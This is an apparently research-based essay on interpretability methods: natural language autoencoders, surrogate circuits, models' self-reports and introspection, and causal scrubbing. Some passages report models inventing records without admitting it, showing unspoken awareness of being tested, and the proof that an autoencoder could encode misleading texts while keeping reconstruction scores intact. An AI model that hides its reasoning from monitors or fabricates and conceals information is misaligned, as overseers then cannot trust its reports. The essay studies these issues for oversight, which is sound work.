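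Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from the texts and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims related to the topic worsened it more than deleting unrelated false claims. A false claim can therefore earn reward by being close to the topic, as when a text about Korean historical records names a source that the passage never mentions. The rate of false claims also stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. These trends are noisy, and all the deleted claims were about the input, not about what the model was doing.

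Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that a reconstruction score can't guarantee a truthful text. Suppose the verbalizer AV follows a code σ that swaps texts one for one, so that a text about trademarks becomes one about copyright and vice versa, and the reconstructor AR reverses the code before reconstructing the input. The round trip is AR∘σ⁻¹∘σ∘AV, which equals AR∘AV, so every reconstruction and every score stays the same. But a person who reads the new texts as ordinary English will form false beliefs. The proof leaves open whether better scores tend to accompany truer texts in practice. Denamganaï cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner that suggests they need not. An autoencoder that started from implausible explanations reached an FVE of 0.68, close to the 0.70 of a standard one, although a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible,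 compared with 7.6% for the standard one.

The best evidence on the other side comes from editing the autoencoder's texts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The autoencoder's text at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, before the model had written any of the second line. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in that text, reconstructed activations from the original and edited versions, and steered the model with the difference. With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some completions were garbled.

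Šekrst and Geld accept that the word "rabbit" identified something that affects the poem, but they deny that this confirms the text's other claims about it. Neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with "grab it", so the steering may have replaced a planned ending, or it may have made words about mice more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recognised the second possibility and tried an edit that didn't name the desired output. They told Opus 4.6 that it would earn a reward for even numbers and asked it for an odd one, and it usually gave an even one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the autoencoder's text, and steering with the difference, made odd answers much more common. This result is harder to dismiss as promoting a word. But the behaviour was brittle, and Šekrst and Geld note that the activation could be a belief about rewards, a copy of the instructions or a tendency towards certain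 outputs, and the steering would have worked in each case.

Denamganaï also reports a result from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. With Chalnev's texts, the right activation could be identified among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Yet linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Chalnev took the retrieval result mostly as a sign that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good.

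Denamganaï's own experiment separates the two abilities. The open model Qwen2.5-7B processed 96 logged conversations between people and ChatGPT, and the autoencoder described one of Qwen's activations from each. A language model wrote short true accounts of each conversation, then two sets of up to eight false versions of each account. One set changed a single claim and the other changed two. A second language model, the judge, had to pick out the true account from among the false versions in each set. Its score is the share of false versions it ranked below the true account, so guessing would give 0.5. Because the judge could reject false versions just for looking odd, Denamganaï also ran the test with evidence from the wrong conversation.

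| What the judge read | True account against accounts of other conversations | True account against altered versions | Altered versions, evidence from the wrong conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.970 | 0.999 | 0.603 |
| Autoencoder's text | 0.857 | 0.615 | 0.563 |

The autoencoder's text was a good indicator of which conversation the activation came from. Against altered versions, it closed only 12% of the gap between the wrong-conversation score and a perfect score. The figure for a second model, Gemma-3-12B, was 26%.

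These accounts concern the content of a conversation, so they test the accuracy of details more than claims about a mechanism. A second experiment comes closer to testing a mechanism. Denamganaï gave both models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, then repeated each question without the hint to see whether the hint had changed the answer. A linear probe on the activation could partly detect whether it had, scoring 0.73 and 0.72 on two benchmarks for Qwen and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma, where guessing gives 0.5. None of the autoencoders' texts mentioned a hint, so they left out information about the cause of the answer that the activations contained, at least at the one position Denamganaï examined.

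### What the texts are good for

A text can still be valuable if it shows a researcher where to look. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The autoencoder's texts kept describing the user as a Russian speaker, well before the prompt gave any clear reason to think so. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to the explanation, which was training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. In another test, AI agents had to work out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved as it did. Agents with an autoencoder could do this without access to that model's training data, which agents with earlier tools could not do reliably.

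*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tests Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on tasks that resemble this kind of auditing. The model was asked to estimate the age of a blog's author, when a book was written, and the native language of an essay's author. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, it answered more accurately from the autoencoder's texts than from the original passage. The texts had brought out knowledge that the model had but could not report. However, Qwen3-8B is a weak reader, and Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than it did from the passages alone.

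Bazzani and Mossing also gave the model clerical tasks it could not complete, and kept the cases where it invented the missing information without admitting it. Some of the autoencoder's texts contained phrases that point to the invention, such as "mock license records". The same test raised a false alarm about 1% of the time on transcripts with no fabrication. An auditor could use such a warning without knowing which circuit produced the invented record.

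Their results over the course of training support Šekrst and Geld. Every score rose during the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the score on a set of mathematics problems fell. For these problems, a judge checked whether the text named a plausible method for reaching the model's answer, such as Vieta's formula. Passing this test would not show that the model had used the method, and the reward did not keep the text passing.

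Bazzani and Mossing then added a reward for accuracy near the end of training, which made claims about the input substantially more accurate. But the judge had instructions to ignore claims that it couldn't check, including those about the model's inner state. The extra training therefore did not directly reward or penalize the claims that a mechanistic explanation needs.

In their own test of whether a hint had caused a wrong answer, neither longer training nor a better autoencoder helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. The results from Denamganaï's probes are evidence against this as a general explanation, although the two studies used different models, hints and positions in the text.

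### Surrogate models

Circuit tracing has a related weakness, because Haiku's addition circuit comes from a replacement model rather than from Haiku itself. Šekrst and Geld compare such surrogates to model organisms in biology, where researchers study a convenient animal and rely on its similarity to another. Two mechanisms that always give the same output will look equally faithful, even if their parts have nothing in common.

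For example, suppose a network computes 2*x* in one part and 2*y* in another, then adds the results, while its surrogate computes *x* + *y* in each of two parts and adds those. Their outputs are identical for every input. When *x* is 3 and *y* is 5, the original adds 6 and 10, the surrogate adds 8 and 8, and both give 16. Someone who used the surrogate to explain the original would wrongly conclude that each part of the original combines the two inputs. Removing one part from each network reveals the mistake, because the original then gives 6 or 10 while the surrogate gives 8.

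Lindsey and colleagues guarded against this by intervening on the real model. They asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas and traced a "Texas" feature that became active before Haiku answered Austin. When they replaced it with a "California" feature, Haiku answered Sacramento. Šekrst and Geld treat this kind of test as the best standard available, because a replacement model that misrepresented Haiku would tend to predict effects that Haiku doesn't show. Intervening reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the features still come from the replacement model.

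An autoencoder's training has no comparable safeguard. The verbalizer is a second language model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it may infer more than the activation contains. They also accept that their method can't currently show how representations combine across layers or which algorithms a model runs. The verbalizer's texts therefore aren't mechanistic explanations by the mechanist's standard, even if their reconstruction score is high.

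### The predictivist reply

Someone who judges explanations by their predictions can agree that the texts fall short but argue that the test is too narrow. Reconstruction concerns only one vector at one position in an unaltered run, and a wider set of interventions would reveal the errors. Removing a part distinguishes the invented network from its surrogate, and permanent damage to the finch's brain corrects the conclusion suggested by sudden silencing. Similarly, strengthening an activation should make bad news gentler if the activation is the decision to soften bad news, but should have other effects if it is an estimate of the reader's social class.

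Šekrst and Geld's own remedy is close to scoring descriptions by predictive adequacy. They propose changing the clause that describes an activation's job and reconstructing activations from both versions of the description. If the reconstruction doesn't change, researchers should mark the clause as unverified. If it does, they should steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check the clause against the resulting behaviour. A description would earn credit in proportion to the counterfactual predictions it gets right.

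Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, give another argument for varied tests. A probe may find a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones, but finding it doesn't show whether the model believes the statements or merely accepts them as good enough to act on. In people, acceptance shifts with the practical stakes, while belief responds to evidence. Friedman and Duede would therefore change the stakes and the evidence separately and see how the model's behavior changes.

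By this standard, the autoencoders' texts have a mixed record so far. In *Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?*, Bai collected texts for prompts that asked Qwen2.5-7B to write a story, and had a judge extract predictions about the story from those texts. The story matched 60.8% of the predictions. That figure is hard to assess without knowing how often guesses from the prompt alone would have been right.

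The two sides still disagree about cases where nobody can yet run a decisive test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the texts mention testing more often when Opus 4.6 is undergoing an evaluation, and tend to mention it less when the prompts are more realistic. They conclude that the texts can reveal a model's unspoken awareness of being tested. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation that tracked artificial-looking prompts would give the same results. The test also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the topic alone might explain the result. A predictivist would test the texts on artificial-looking requests from real users and would treat the two readings as equally well supported until someone runs that experiment, while a mechanist would say that one of them may already be wrong.

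Predictivists and mechanists would also disagree about two accounts that made the same predictions about every possible intervention. A predictivist would see nothing left to decide, but a mechanist could hold that only one account describes how the model works, unless both describe the same mechanism at different levels. Yet even the predictivist has to assume that the model has parts, because an instruction to replace the features for 6 + 9 has a definite meaning only if Haiku contains something that corresponds to them.

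## Whether a model's reports about itself should count as test data

Predictivists and mechanists both test an explanation by intervening on a model and observing what it does. A model's statements about itself are part of what it does, so a complete explanation should predict them too. But those statements may still be useless for choosing between explanations of something else the model does. If Claude 3.5 Haiku learned to explain addition separately from learning to add, someone who only wants to know how it adds could reasonably ignore its claim that it carried the 1.

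### Studying reports without believing them

The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed a method for studying what people say about their own minds. He called it heterophenomenology, the study of another person's experience. The researcher records what subjects say, treats it as a description of how things seem to them, and stays neutral about whether it is true. The researcher then uses any other available evidence to explain why they said it. Dennett (2003) argued that this method extends ordinary experimental science to all of human consciousness without breaking any of science's rules.

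Someone who has just stepped off a roundabout may say that the room is spinning. She is wrong about the room, but her statement still needs an explanation, which is that the fluid in her inner ear hasn't stopped moving. A theory of balance that couldn't predict her statement would be incomplete.

*Killing the Straw Man, Dennett and Phenomenology* (Zahavi, 2007) quotes Dennett's summary that "the reports are the data, they are not reports of data", and notes that Dennett called his method black-box psychology. Researchers who study language models can also compare a report with the model's activations, and change those activations to see whether the report changes.

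That extra evidence makes complete neutrality harder to justify. Piccinini argues in *A Note on Heterophenomenology* that researchers should use all their evidence, including behaviour and neurology, to decide what data to extract from a report. On this view, Haiku's explanation could have counted as evidence about how Haiku adds if it had matched the traced circuit. Because the two don't match, the explanation is evidence only about how Haiku talks.

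### The two-model test

Reports would be more valuable if models had privileged access, meaning information about themselves that an outsider could not get from their inputs alone. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) designed an early test for such access in *Looking Inward*. They trained a model to answer hypothetical questions about its own behaviour. For example, if the model would continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" with "Togo", it should answer "o" when asked what the second character of its response would be. They also trained a second model on the same number of records of the first model's behaviour. If the first model had learned only from the records, the second should predict the first's behaviour on new tasks as well as the first does.

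Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour with 31.8% accuracy. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the results. More training data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

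After GPT-4o had learned to predict its own behaviour, Binder and colleagues also changed that behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no hypothetical questions. On prompts where GPT-4o's behaviour changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it had not simply memorised facts about its earlier behaviour.

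Models did no better than guessing the most common answer when predicting features of their own long responses, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether hints or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would sway their answers. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

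Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, first computing the answer they would give and then reporting the requested property of it. That would explain the failures with long responses, which a model can't compute in one step. It would also limit what such reports can contribute to interpretability, because Haiku could predict by simulating itself that it would answer 95 without having any information about whether it carries the one.

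### Reporting what drives a choice

In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues asked models about the factors behind their choices, using a design that Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau later developed further. The 2025 study used 100 invented characters, who each made one type of decision. Macbeth, for instance, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute and always chose the option with the higher weighted total. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per character but never showed the models the weights.

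The researchers then estimated how heavily each model weighted each attribute in its new choices. They asked the model to report these weights in separate conversations, so it couldn't work them out by looking back at its choices.

| Correlation between reported weights and the weights behind the model's choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before it learned the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
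| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After also training on correct reports about other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and 0.75 means about 56%. Plunkett and colleagues compare these correlations with results from people, whose reported and actual weights have correlated at up to about 0.80.

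Because the weights are random, this is a good test of the rival account that a model explains its choices by guessing what most people would care about. A model couldn't guess from common sense that this Macbeth likes low ceilings, so the account predicts correlations near zero. The original models fit that prediction, but the trained models' reports refute the account.

Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspect, because training a model to have a preference may also have taught it to describe that preference correctly without introspecting. Both explanations predict the correlation between the models' choices and their reports, so telling them apart requires testing whether the choice and the report share a cause.

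Training on correct reports also made the models more accurate about characters whose preferences they had not been taught, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This result is encouraging but harder to interpret, because the weights for these characters came from each model's own ideas about things like which cereal Jean Valjean would like. Common sense could have shaped both the choices and the reports.

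### Training models to report experiments on themselves

Decision weights summarise behaviour but don't show which parts of the network produce it. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) came closer to mechanisms by training models to state the results of interpretability experiments. In one task, an explainer model had to predict whether patching activations from "Rome is the capital of" into "Paris is the capital of" would change the target model's answer, and to what. In another, it had to predict the effect of deleting a hint, such as "Hint: A", from a multiple-choice question.

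The explainer was either a further-trained copy of the target or a different model with the same training. The table gives the share of cases in which it got the whole result right.

| Experiment | Target model | Explained by a copy of itself | Explained by the other model | Explained by itself, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Patching | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6% | 41.7% | 3.2% |
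| Deleting a hint | Qwen3-8B | 62.7% | 14.6% | 30.2% |
| Deleting a hint | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 18.2% | 33.1% | 21.0% |

The copy did better in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, Qwen explained Llama better than Llama explained itself. Li, Guo and colleagues attribute this to Llama being a weak explainer in general, and point out that Llama still explained itself better than it explained Qwen.

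It isn't clear that the copies succeeded by reading their own activations. The explainer's input normally included the patched activation. When the researchers withheld it, Qwen's accuracy about itself fell only to 59.9%, still higher than Llama's accuracy with the activation. Qwen may have had an advantage partly because it had information about which facts it would normally recall.

Another task was to describe which inputs activate a given feature. The researchers scored each description by how well it predicted the real activations. On activations from ordinary text, a copy of the target model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 49.7 out of 100. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 33.8, even after training to translate between the two models' activations. But Llama 3 8B, a close relative of the target, scored 49.3, which was not significantly different from the copy's score. The advantage therefore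 came from having activations similar to the target's, which a different model can also have.

If a model learned to report on itself from patching results, its report about a new patch predicts the result of an experiment that someone could run. The prediction may save time, but the experiment is better evidence for choosing between two circuits.

Belinda Li, an MIT researcher and that study's first author, calls this approach introspective interpretability. In *Introspective Interpretability*, she defines a model as introspective if it shows "privileged, causal self-consistency" between its explanations and its mechanisms or behaviour. Her example is a model that makes medical diagnoses.

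- Self-consistency means that the model describes itself accurately. If it changes a diagnosis to match a user's suggestion, it should say that the suggestion influenced it.
- Causality means that a change in the behaviour changes the description, and the reverse. Training the model to say that it ignores users' suggestions should make it more likely to ignore them.
- Privileged access means that the model explains itself better than another model could with the same resources and access to its inputs and outputs.

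If a model's reports about itself could change its circuits, that would help someone who wants to control the model, but it would make testing harder. Someone comparing two explanations of an existing circuit needs the report to depend on the circuit, and would prefer that giving the report not change it.

### Confabulation

People, like language models, can be wrong about the causes of their own behaviour. Giving a sincere but invented explanation is called confabulation. In a study that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to choose the pair on the right, but none of them mentioned its position as a reason, and almost all denied that it had mattered.

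Nisbett and Wilson also found that observers who had only read about an experiment often gave the same explanations as its subjects. This comparison resembles the two-model test, and the subjects had no advantage over the observers. The subjects seemed to rely on common beliefs about why people do things, which the observers also knew. Haiku's account of carrying the 1 fits this pattern.

One reply is that the reliability of self-reports depends on the question. Popular theories couldn't have supplied the random weights in the experiments by Plunkett and colleagues, and people also do fairly well when researchers ask them about weights. Dennett would reply that the shoppers' explanations are data anyway, since psychologists have to explain why people talk about the knit when the position decided their choice. That is true, but the explanations then provide evidence about how shoppers justify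 their choices and very little about how they choose.

### Comparing a model with its near-twins

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tried to correct a weakness in the two-model test. Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so Llama may predict itself better only because GPT-4o is a poor stand-in for it. A fairer comparison would use a model almost identical to Llama. If Llama still predicted itself better, that would be stronger evidence of privileged access.

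Song and colleagues tested 21 open models on grammar. They measured a model's preference between two sentences, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", in two ways:

- The direct measure was log *P*(*S*₁) − log *P*(*S*₂), where *P* is the probability that the model gives to each sentence.
- The reported measure came from asking the model which sentence was better and comparing the probabilities of its two possible answers.

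They then correlated each model's reported preferences with its own direct preferences and with those of every other model. Some pairs of models differed only in the random numbers at the start of training. If a model has privileged access, its reports should match its own direct preferences better than those of the other model in such a pair.

Song and colleagues found no such effect. The more similar two models were, the better one's reports predicted the other's probabilities, but a model had no advantage beyond that similarity in predicting its own. The correlation between a model's reports and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment on choosing the next word gave the same result, even for random strings of words, which have no right answer that could make all the models agree.

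The Llama 3 8B finding supports this criticism, since a close relative described the target's features as well as a copy did. But the experiment in which Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour partly counters it. The old and new versions were close relatives, yet the new version's predictions matched its own behaviour better than the old version's. Song and colleagues also did not train their models in self-report, and in the earlier study GPT-4o was barely more accurate before such training than always guessing the most common answer. They acknowledge that their result is null and that other models or settings might produce a different one.

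Privileged access, which would make a model a uniquely good source of information about itself, also matters less when we treat the model's reports as test data than when we treat them as testimony. A report can help us choose between two accounts of a circuit as long as it depends on that circuit, even if a sibling model could have produced the same report.

### Changing the prompt but not the intervention

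A model's report could instead depend on the wording around the question. Konrad tested this in *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), using steering vectors for joy, anger, fear and calm in three open models. Konrad first recorded how each model answered questions while a vector was steering it, then asked an unsteered copy to report what it would answer under one named vector, the target. Some prompts included example answers the model had given under a vector other than the target.

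Each report's score was its vocabulary overlap with the wrong vector's answer minus its overlap with the target's answer. A positive score means the report was closer to the wrong answer. Konrad also repeated the test in a structured format, in which the prompt could state which vector had produced the examples.

| Format | Examples in the prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
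| Ordinary text | None | −0.025 | −0.022 | −0.012 |
| Ordinary text | Four from the wrong vector | +0.030 | +0.044 | +0.114 |
| Structured | Wrong vector, no label | +0.012 | +0.053 | +0.067 |
| Structured | Wrong vector, correctly labelled | −0.002 | −0.016 | +0.010 |
| Structured | Wrong vector, labelled as the target | −0.010 | +0.094 | +0.041 |

The examples shifted all three models' reports towards the wrong answer, even though the named intervention stayed the same. Labelling the examples correctly removed most of the shift.

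Konrad also gives a general argument that accuracy can't show where a report comes from. Suppose a model's reports do depend on its internal state, and the intervention stays fixed. Each prompt then gives every possible report some probability. One can always define another mechanism that produces each report with the same probability without using the state. The two mechanisms' probabilities can differ only when someone changes the state.

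The argument is sound, but the experiment is a weak test of reports made under intervention. The model that gave the report was unaltered, so it had no unusual state to detect and could only imagine one from the state's name. It also did this badly. The steered answers themselves would have scored between −0.75 and −0.96, but the reports scored near −0.02 without misleading examples, so the models barely favoured the right answer even before those examples disrupted their reports.

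The control would still be useful to researchers who alter a model's internals and ask what it notices. They could vary the examples in the prompt while keeping the alteration fixed. If the report changes to match the examples, an explanation that attributes the report to the altered state has given a wrong prediction.

### When a report is admissible

*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) sets a general standard for when a report is evidence of what it describes. It borrows from the philosophy of testimony the idea that a statement is evidence of a fact only if the fact played some part in producing it. A recording of someone saying "It's raining" is not evidence of today's weather, even if the speaker was right at the time. Šekrst calls a report about a model's inner states admissible only if it meets three conditions.

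- Frame invariance: the report stays the same when someone rephrases the question or adds a contrary assumption, provided that the state has not changed.
- Self-specificity: the word "I" refers to the model that produces the report, however someone asks the question.
- Provenance: either no stage of training selected texts that made this wording the model's default reply, or the report demonstrably depends on an internal state. In the latter case, researchers must identify the state by something other than its tendency to produce such reports, and changing it while the prompt stays fixed must change the report.

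Šekrst applied the standard to small models, including OLMo 2 1B, whose developers published its stages of training. When asked whether it was conscious, the finished model said no 23 times out of 25. When the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it said yes 19 times out of 25. Demanding a one-word answer without hedging raised the number of yeses from 2 to 9, so the answers fail frame invariance.

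The wording of the denials came from a late stage of training. The phrase "as an AI language model" appears 0.28 times per billion tokens in a collection of text similar to OLMo's original training data, and about 2,664 times per billion in the much smaller set of example conversations that later taught the model to act as an assistant. Without the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak, the model referred to itself as an AI in 5.2% of answers, down from 33.8%.

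The pattern extends beyond one small model. Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, gave a questionnaire to 67 open models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. After the training, 62 of them agreed more with statements about warmth, absorption and meaning. In a separate group of 41 models, the quarter least willing to claim distress and similar states averaged 0.19 out of 1 on distress items when answering as themselves. They averaged 0.47 when simulating a person, so they could readily produce such claims but didn't apply them to themselves.

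Šekrst stresses that this discredits a model's denials of consciousness as much as its affirmations. If developers trained a model to say that it isn't conscious, its denial is not evidence that it lacks consciousness.

The demand for independent identification matters most for interpretability. Suppose researchers average a model's activations when it claims to be conscious, subtract the average when it denies being conscious, and add the resulting vector to the model's activations. The model then claims consciousness more often. Treating this as a successful intervention on an inner state is circular, because the researchers defined the vector by its association with those claims. Šekrst makes this criticism of a study by Kim and colleagues. Concept injection avoids the problem when researchers obtain the vector for a concept from unrelated text. Šekrst accepts Lindsey's results as a limited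 example of meeting the demand, although others dispute how to interpret them.

Haiku's features for 6 + 9 also qualify as independently identified, because researchers found them from the sums that activate them, without consulting anything Haiku said about addition. If replacing them with the 9 + 9 features made Haiku report that the ones digits sum to 18, the report would begin to meet the provenance condition. This would require that the answer printed in the conversation stayed at 95 and that Haiku couldn't work backwards from 98.

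### Reports of subjective experience

The condition is hardest to meet when nobody knows what state to look for. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) told seven models to focus on their own focusing, then asked what direct subjective experience they had, if any. Five models described an experience in all 50 trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 66%. Six of the seven almost never did so after writing about Roman history or consciousness as a concept. The seventh, Claude 4 Opus, did so in 82% of trials after writing about history and 22% after writing about consciousness.

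Berg and colleagues altered features related to deception and roleplay in Llama 3.3 70B and asked whether it was conscious. Its answer was yes in 96% of trials when they suppressed the features and in 16% when they strengthened them. The model was also more accurate with the features suppressed than with them strengthened on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. The researchers suggest that the model may be roleplaying when it denies having experiences, not when it claims them.

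Šekrst denies that this experiment meets the provenance condition, because the features it changed aren't the state that the reports describe. On a literal reading, it could seem to meet the condition, since the features are labeled as concerning deception and roleplay, not reports of experience, and changing them changed the reports. But a drug that made patients less shy about admitting to headaches would also change what they say, without showing which of them had headaches. To meet the condition, researchers would have to identify the experience itself in some other way and then change it.

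Frame invariance is also hard to apply here. Instructing a model to focus on its own focusing might change its state, which would make a different answer appropriate, or it might just invite a certain style of writing. Without an independent way to identify the state, nobody can tell which happened. The same uncertainty applies to the denials after the other prompts, so neither kind of report settles whether the models have experiences. Berg and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they acknowledge that models may be drawing on human descriptions of experience in their training text without representing this as roleplay.

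The reports are still useful for testing accounts of why models make such claims. If the claims are a performance, strengthening the roleplay features should produce more of them, but it produced fewer. If suppressing the features instead weakens the model's training against all forbidden answers, it should also produce more violent and sexual content, but the researchers found little or no systematic change. These tests depend on the features being labeled correctly, but they don't require anyone to believe what Llama said.

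### Poor testimony and useful data

Those who distrust self-reports generally accept their use as test data. Šekrst says that an inadmissible statement can still be excellent evidence about the model in other ways, especially about the training text that led it to speak as it does. Konrad accepts reports as evidence of how a model behaves in a given prompt environment. Song and colleagues found that models' answers about grammar were informative, since they were mostly correct and weakly related to the probabilities that models give to sentences, but found no sign that a model had special access to its own probabilities.

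Those who make more use of self-reports also concede that such reports have limits as evidence. Plunkett and colleagues don't treat accurate reports as proof of introspection, and Binder and colleagues found introspection only on simple tasks. Dennett's method does not require a report to be true.

They can still disagree about how much weight to give a report, because it may be strong evidence about one mechanism and almost no evidence about another. OLMo's denials are strong evidence about its training conversations but not yet evidence about its inner states. Haiku's explanation that it carries the 1 would be evidence about how it adds only if researchers showed that the explanation changes when they alter the adding circuit.

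## What causal scrubbing and ablation can rule out

Researchers would have little need for a model's self-reports if experiments on its internals could eliminate every false account of how it works. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an ambitious attempt at such an experiment, *Causal Scrubbing*, in 2022. An ordinary ablation tests a claim about one component, but causal scrubbing tests a whole account at once by making every replacement of the model's internal activations that the account implies should be harmless.

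### From a hypothesis to a set of swaps

A hypothesis in causal scrubbing has three parts:

- a graph of the model's own computation, which researchers may rewrite as long as it gives the same output on every input in the dataset
- a smaller graph that states the proposed algorithm
- a map that assigns each step of the algorithm to a part of the model

The map implies only which inputs are interchangeable, not what an activation should look like. If a component represents whether a number is greater than 3, its activation when the number is 5 should work just as well when the number is 8.

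Redwood Research illustrates causal scrubbing with a small network that takes three numbers as input. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second, and part D outputs yes if either check succeeds. Under this hypothesis, the third number and part C don't affect the output.

1. Choose a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7). The correct answer is yes.
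2. Start at the output and work backwards. D's activation may come from any input with the same answer, such as (1, 9, 2).
3. To compute D, take A's activation from an input that agrees with (1, 9, 2) about the first number, which isn't greater than 3. An input that starts with 2 will do. Take B's activation from an input whose second number is greater than 3, such as 7.
4. Take C's activation from a random input. If several irrelevant parts feed into the same step, they share one random input.
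5. Run D on this mixture and compare its answer with the correct answer for (5, 6, 7).

Researchers repeat this for many reference inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before, even though almost nothing inside it still comes from the original input.

Now suppose each number is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 9, and someone wrongly claims that only the first number matters. Scrubbing would then give B a random second number. The network would still be right whenever the first number was greater than 3, but only 52% of the time otherwise. Its overall error rate would rise from 0 to 19.2%.

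The score compares this damage with the result of shuffling the correct answers among the inputs:

fraction recovered = (*L*_shuffled − *L*_scrubbed) / (*L*_shuffled − *L*_model)

*L* is normally the loss, which is higher when the model gives the correct answer a lower probability. If *L* were the error rate instead, the false claim would score (26.9 − 19.2) / 26.9, or 29%, and the true hypothesis would score 100%. Scores can be negative or above 100%.

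### Checking brackets

The Redwood team first tried causal scrubbing on a three-layer transformer that classified strings of brackets as valid or invalid, similar to the models Li and colleagues later studied. The transformer classified 99.99% of the test strings correctly. Earlier work had suggested that two of its attention heads compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets, while a third checks the nesting. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues report in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* how this hypothesis and its revisions performed.

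| Hypothesis | Loss | Recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads compare the counts and one checks the nesting | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The first two heads also check that the string starts with an opening bracket | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| As above, specifying where the first two heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| As in the second row, specifying how the third head checks each position | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
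| All of these details together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled answers | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The results led to several revisions. Adding the check on the first bracket cut the loss on valid strings from 1.31 to 0.65. The team also revised its assumption that an early head attends only to the brackets from its own position onwards. The head attends a little to earlier brackets too, and allowing for this raised the score for the nesting check from 77% to 84%.

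However, the first score of 88% did not reveal that the check on the first bracket was missing. Chan and colleagues point out that the method barely penalises a wrong feature that is highly correlated with the right one. On the paths to the first two heads, replacing the early head's output with its output on a random input lowered the score only from 88% to 84%.

The percentages also make the hypotheses look better than they are. About 26% of the strings were valid, so always predicting a 26% chance of validity, regardless of the brackets, would give a loss of about 0.57 (assuming natural logarithms) and count as recovering 87%. The most detailed hypothesis did worse than this by loss, although its accuracy of 82% was better than the 74% available from always answering "invalid". The scrubbed model can be confidently wrong, which raises the loss sharply. A score of 72% therefore doesn't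 mean that the hypothesis explains 72% of the mechanism.

### Continuing repeated text

The second test concerned induction heads, which help a model continue text that appeared earlier in its input. If a passage contains "Mr. Dursley" and later "Mrs. Durs", an induction head attends to what followed the earlier "urs" and predicts "ley".

Like other attention heads, an induction head compares a query with keys from earlier positions and copies information from the values at the positions that match. In the standard account, the query and values come directly from the tokens, while the keys come from a head in the layer below that records which token came before each position.

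Chan and colleagues tested this on a two-layer model without MLPs, using text where induction was likely to help. Giving the induction heads a different text raised the model's loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The scores below are shares of that 0.053 increase, first for scrubbing each input separately and then for scrubbing all three together.

| Hypothesis | Query | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
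| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Other first-layer heads also contribute, through their average attention to nearby tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
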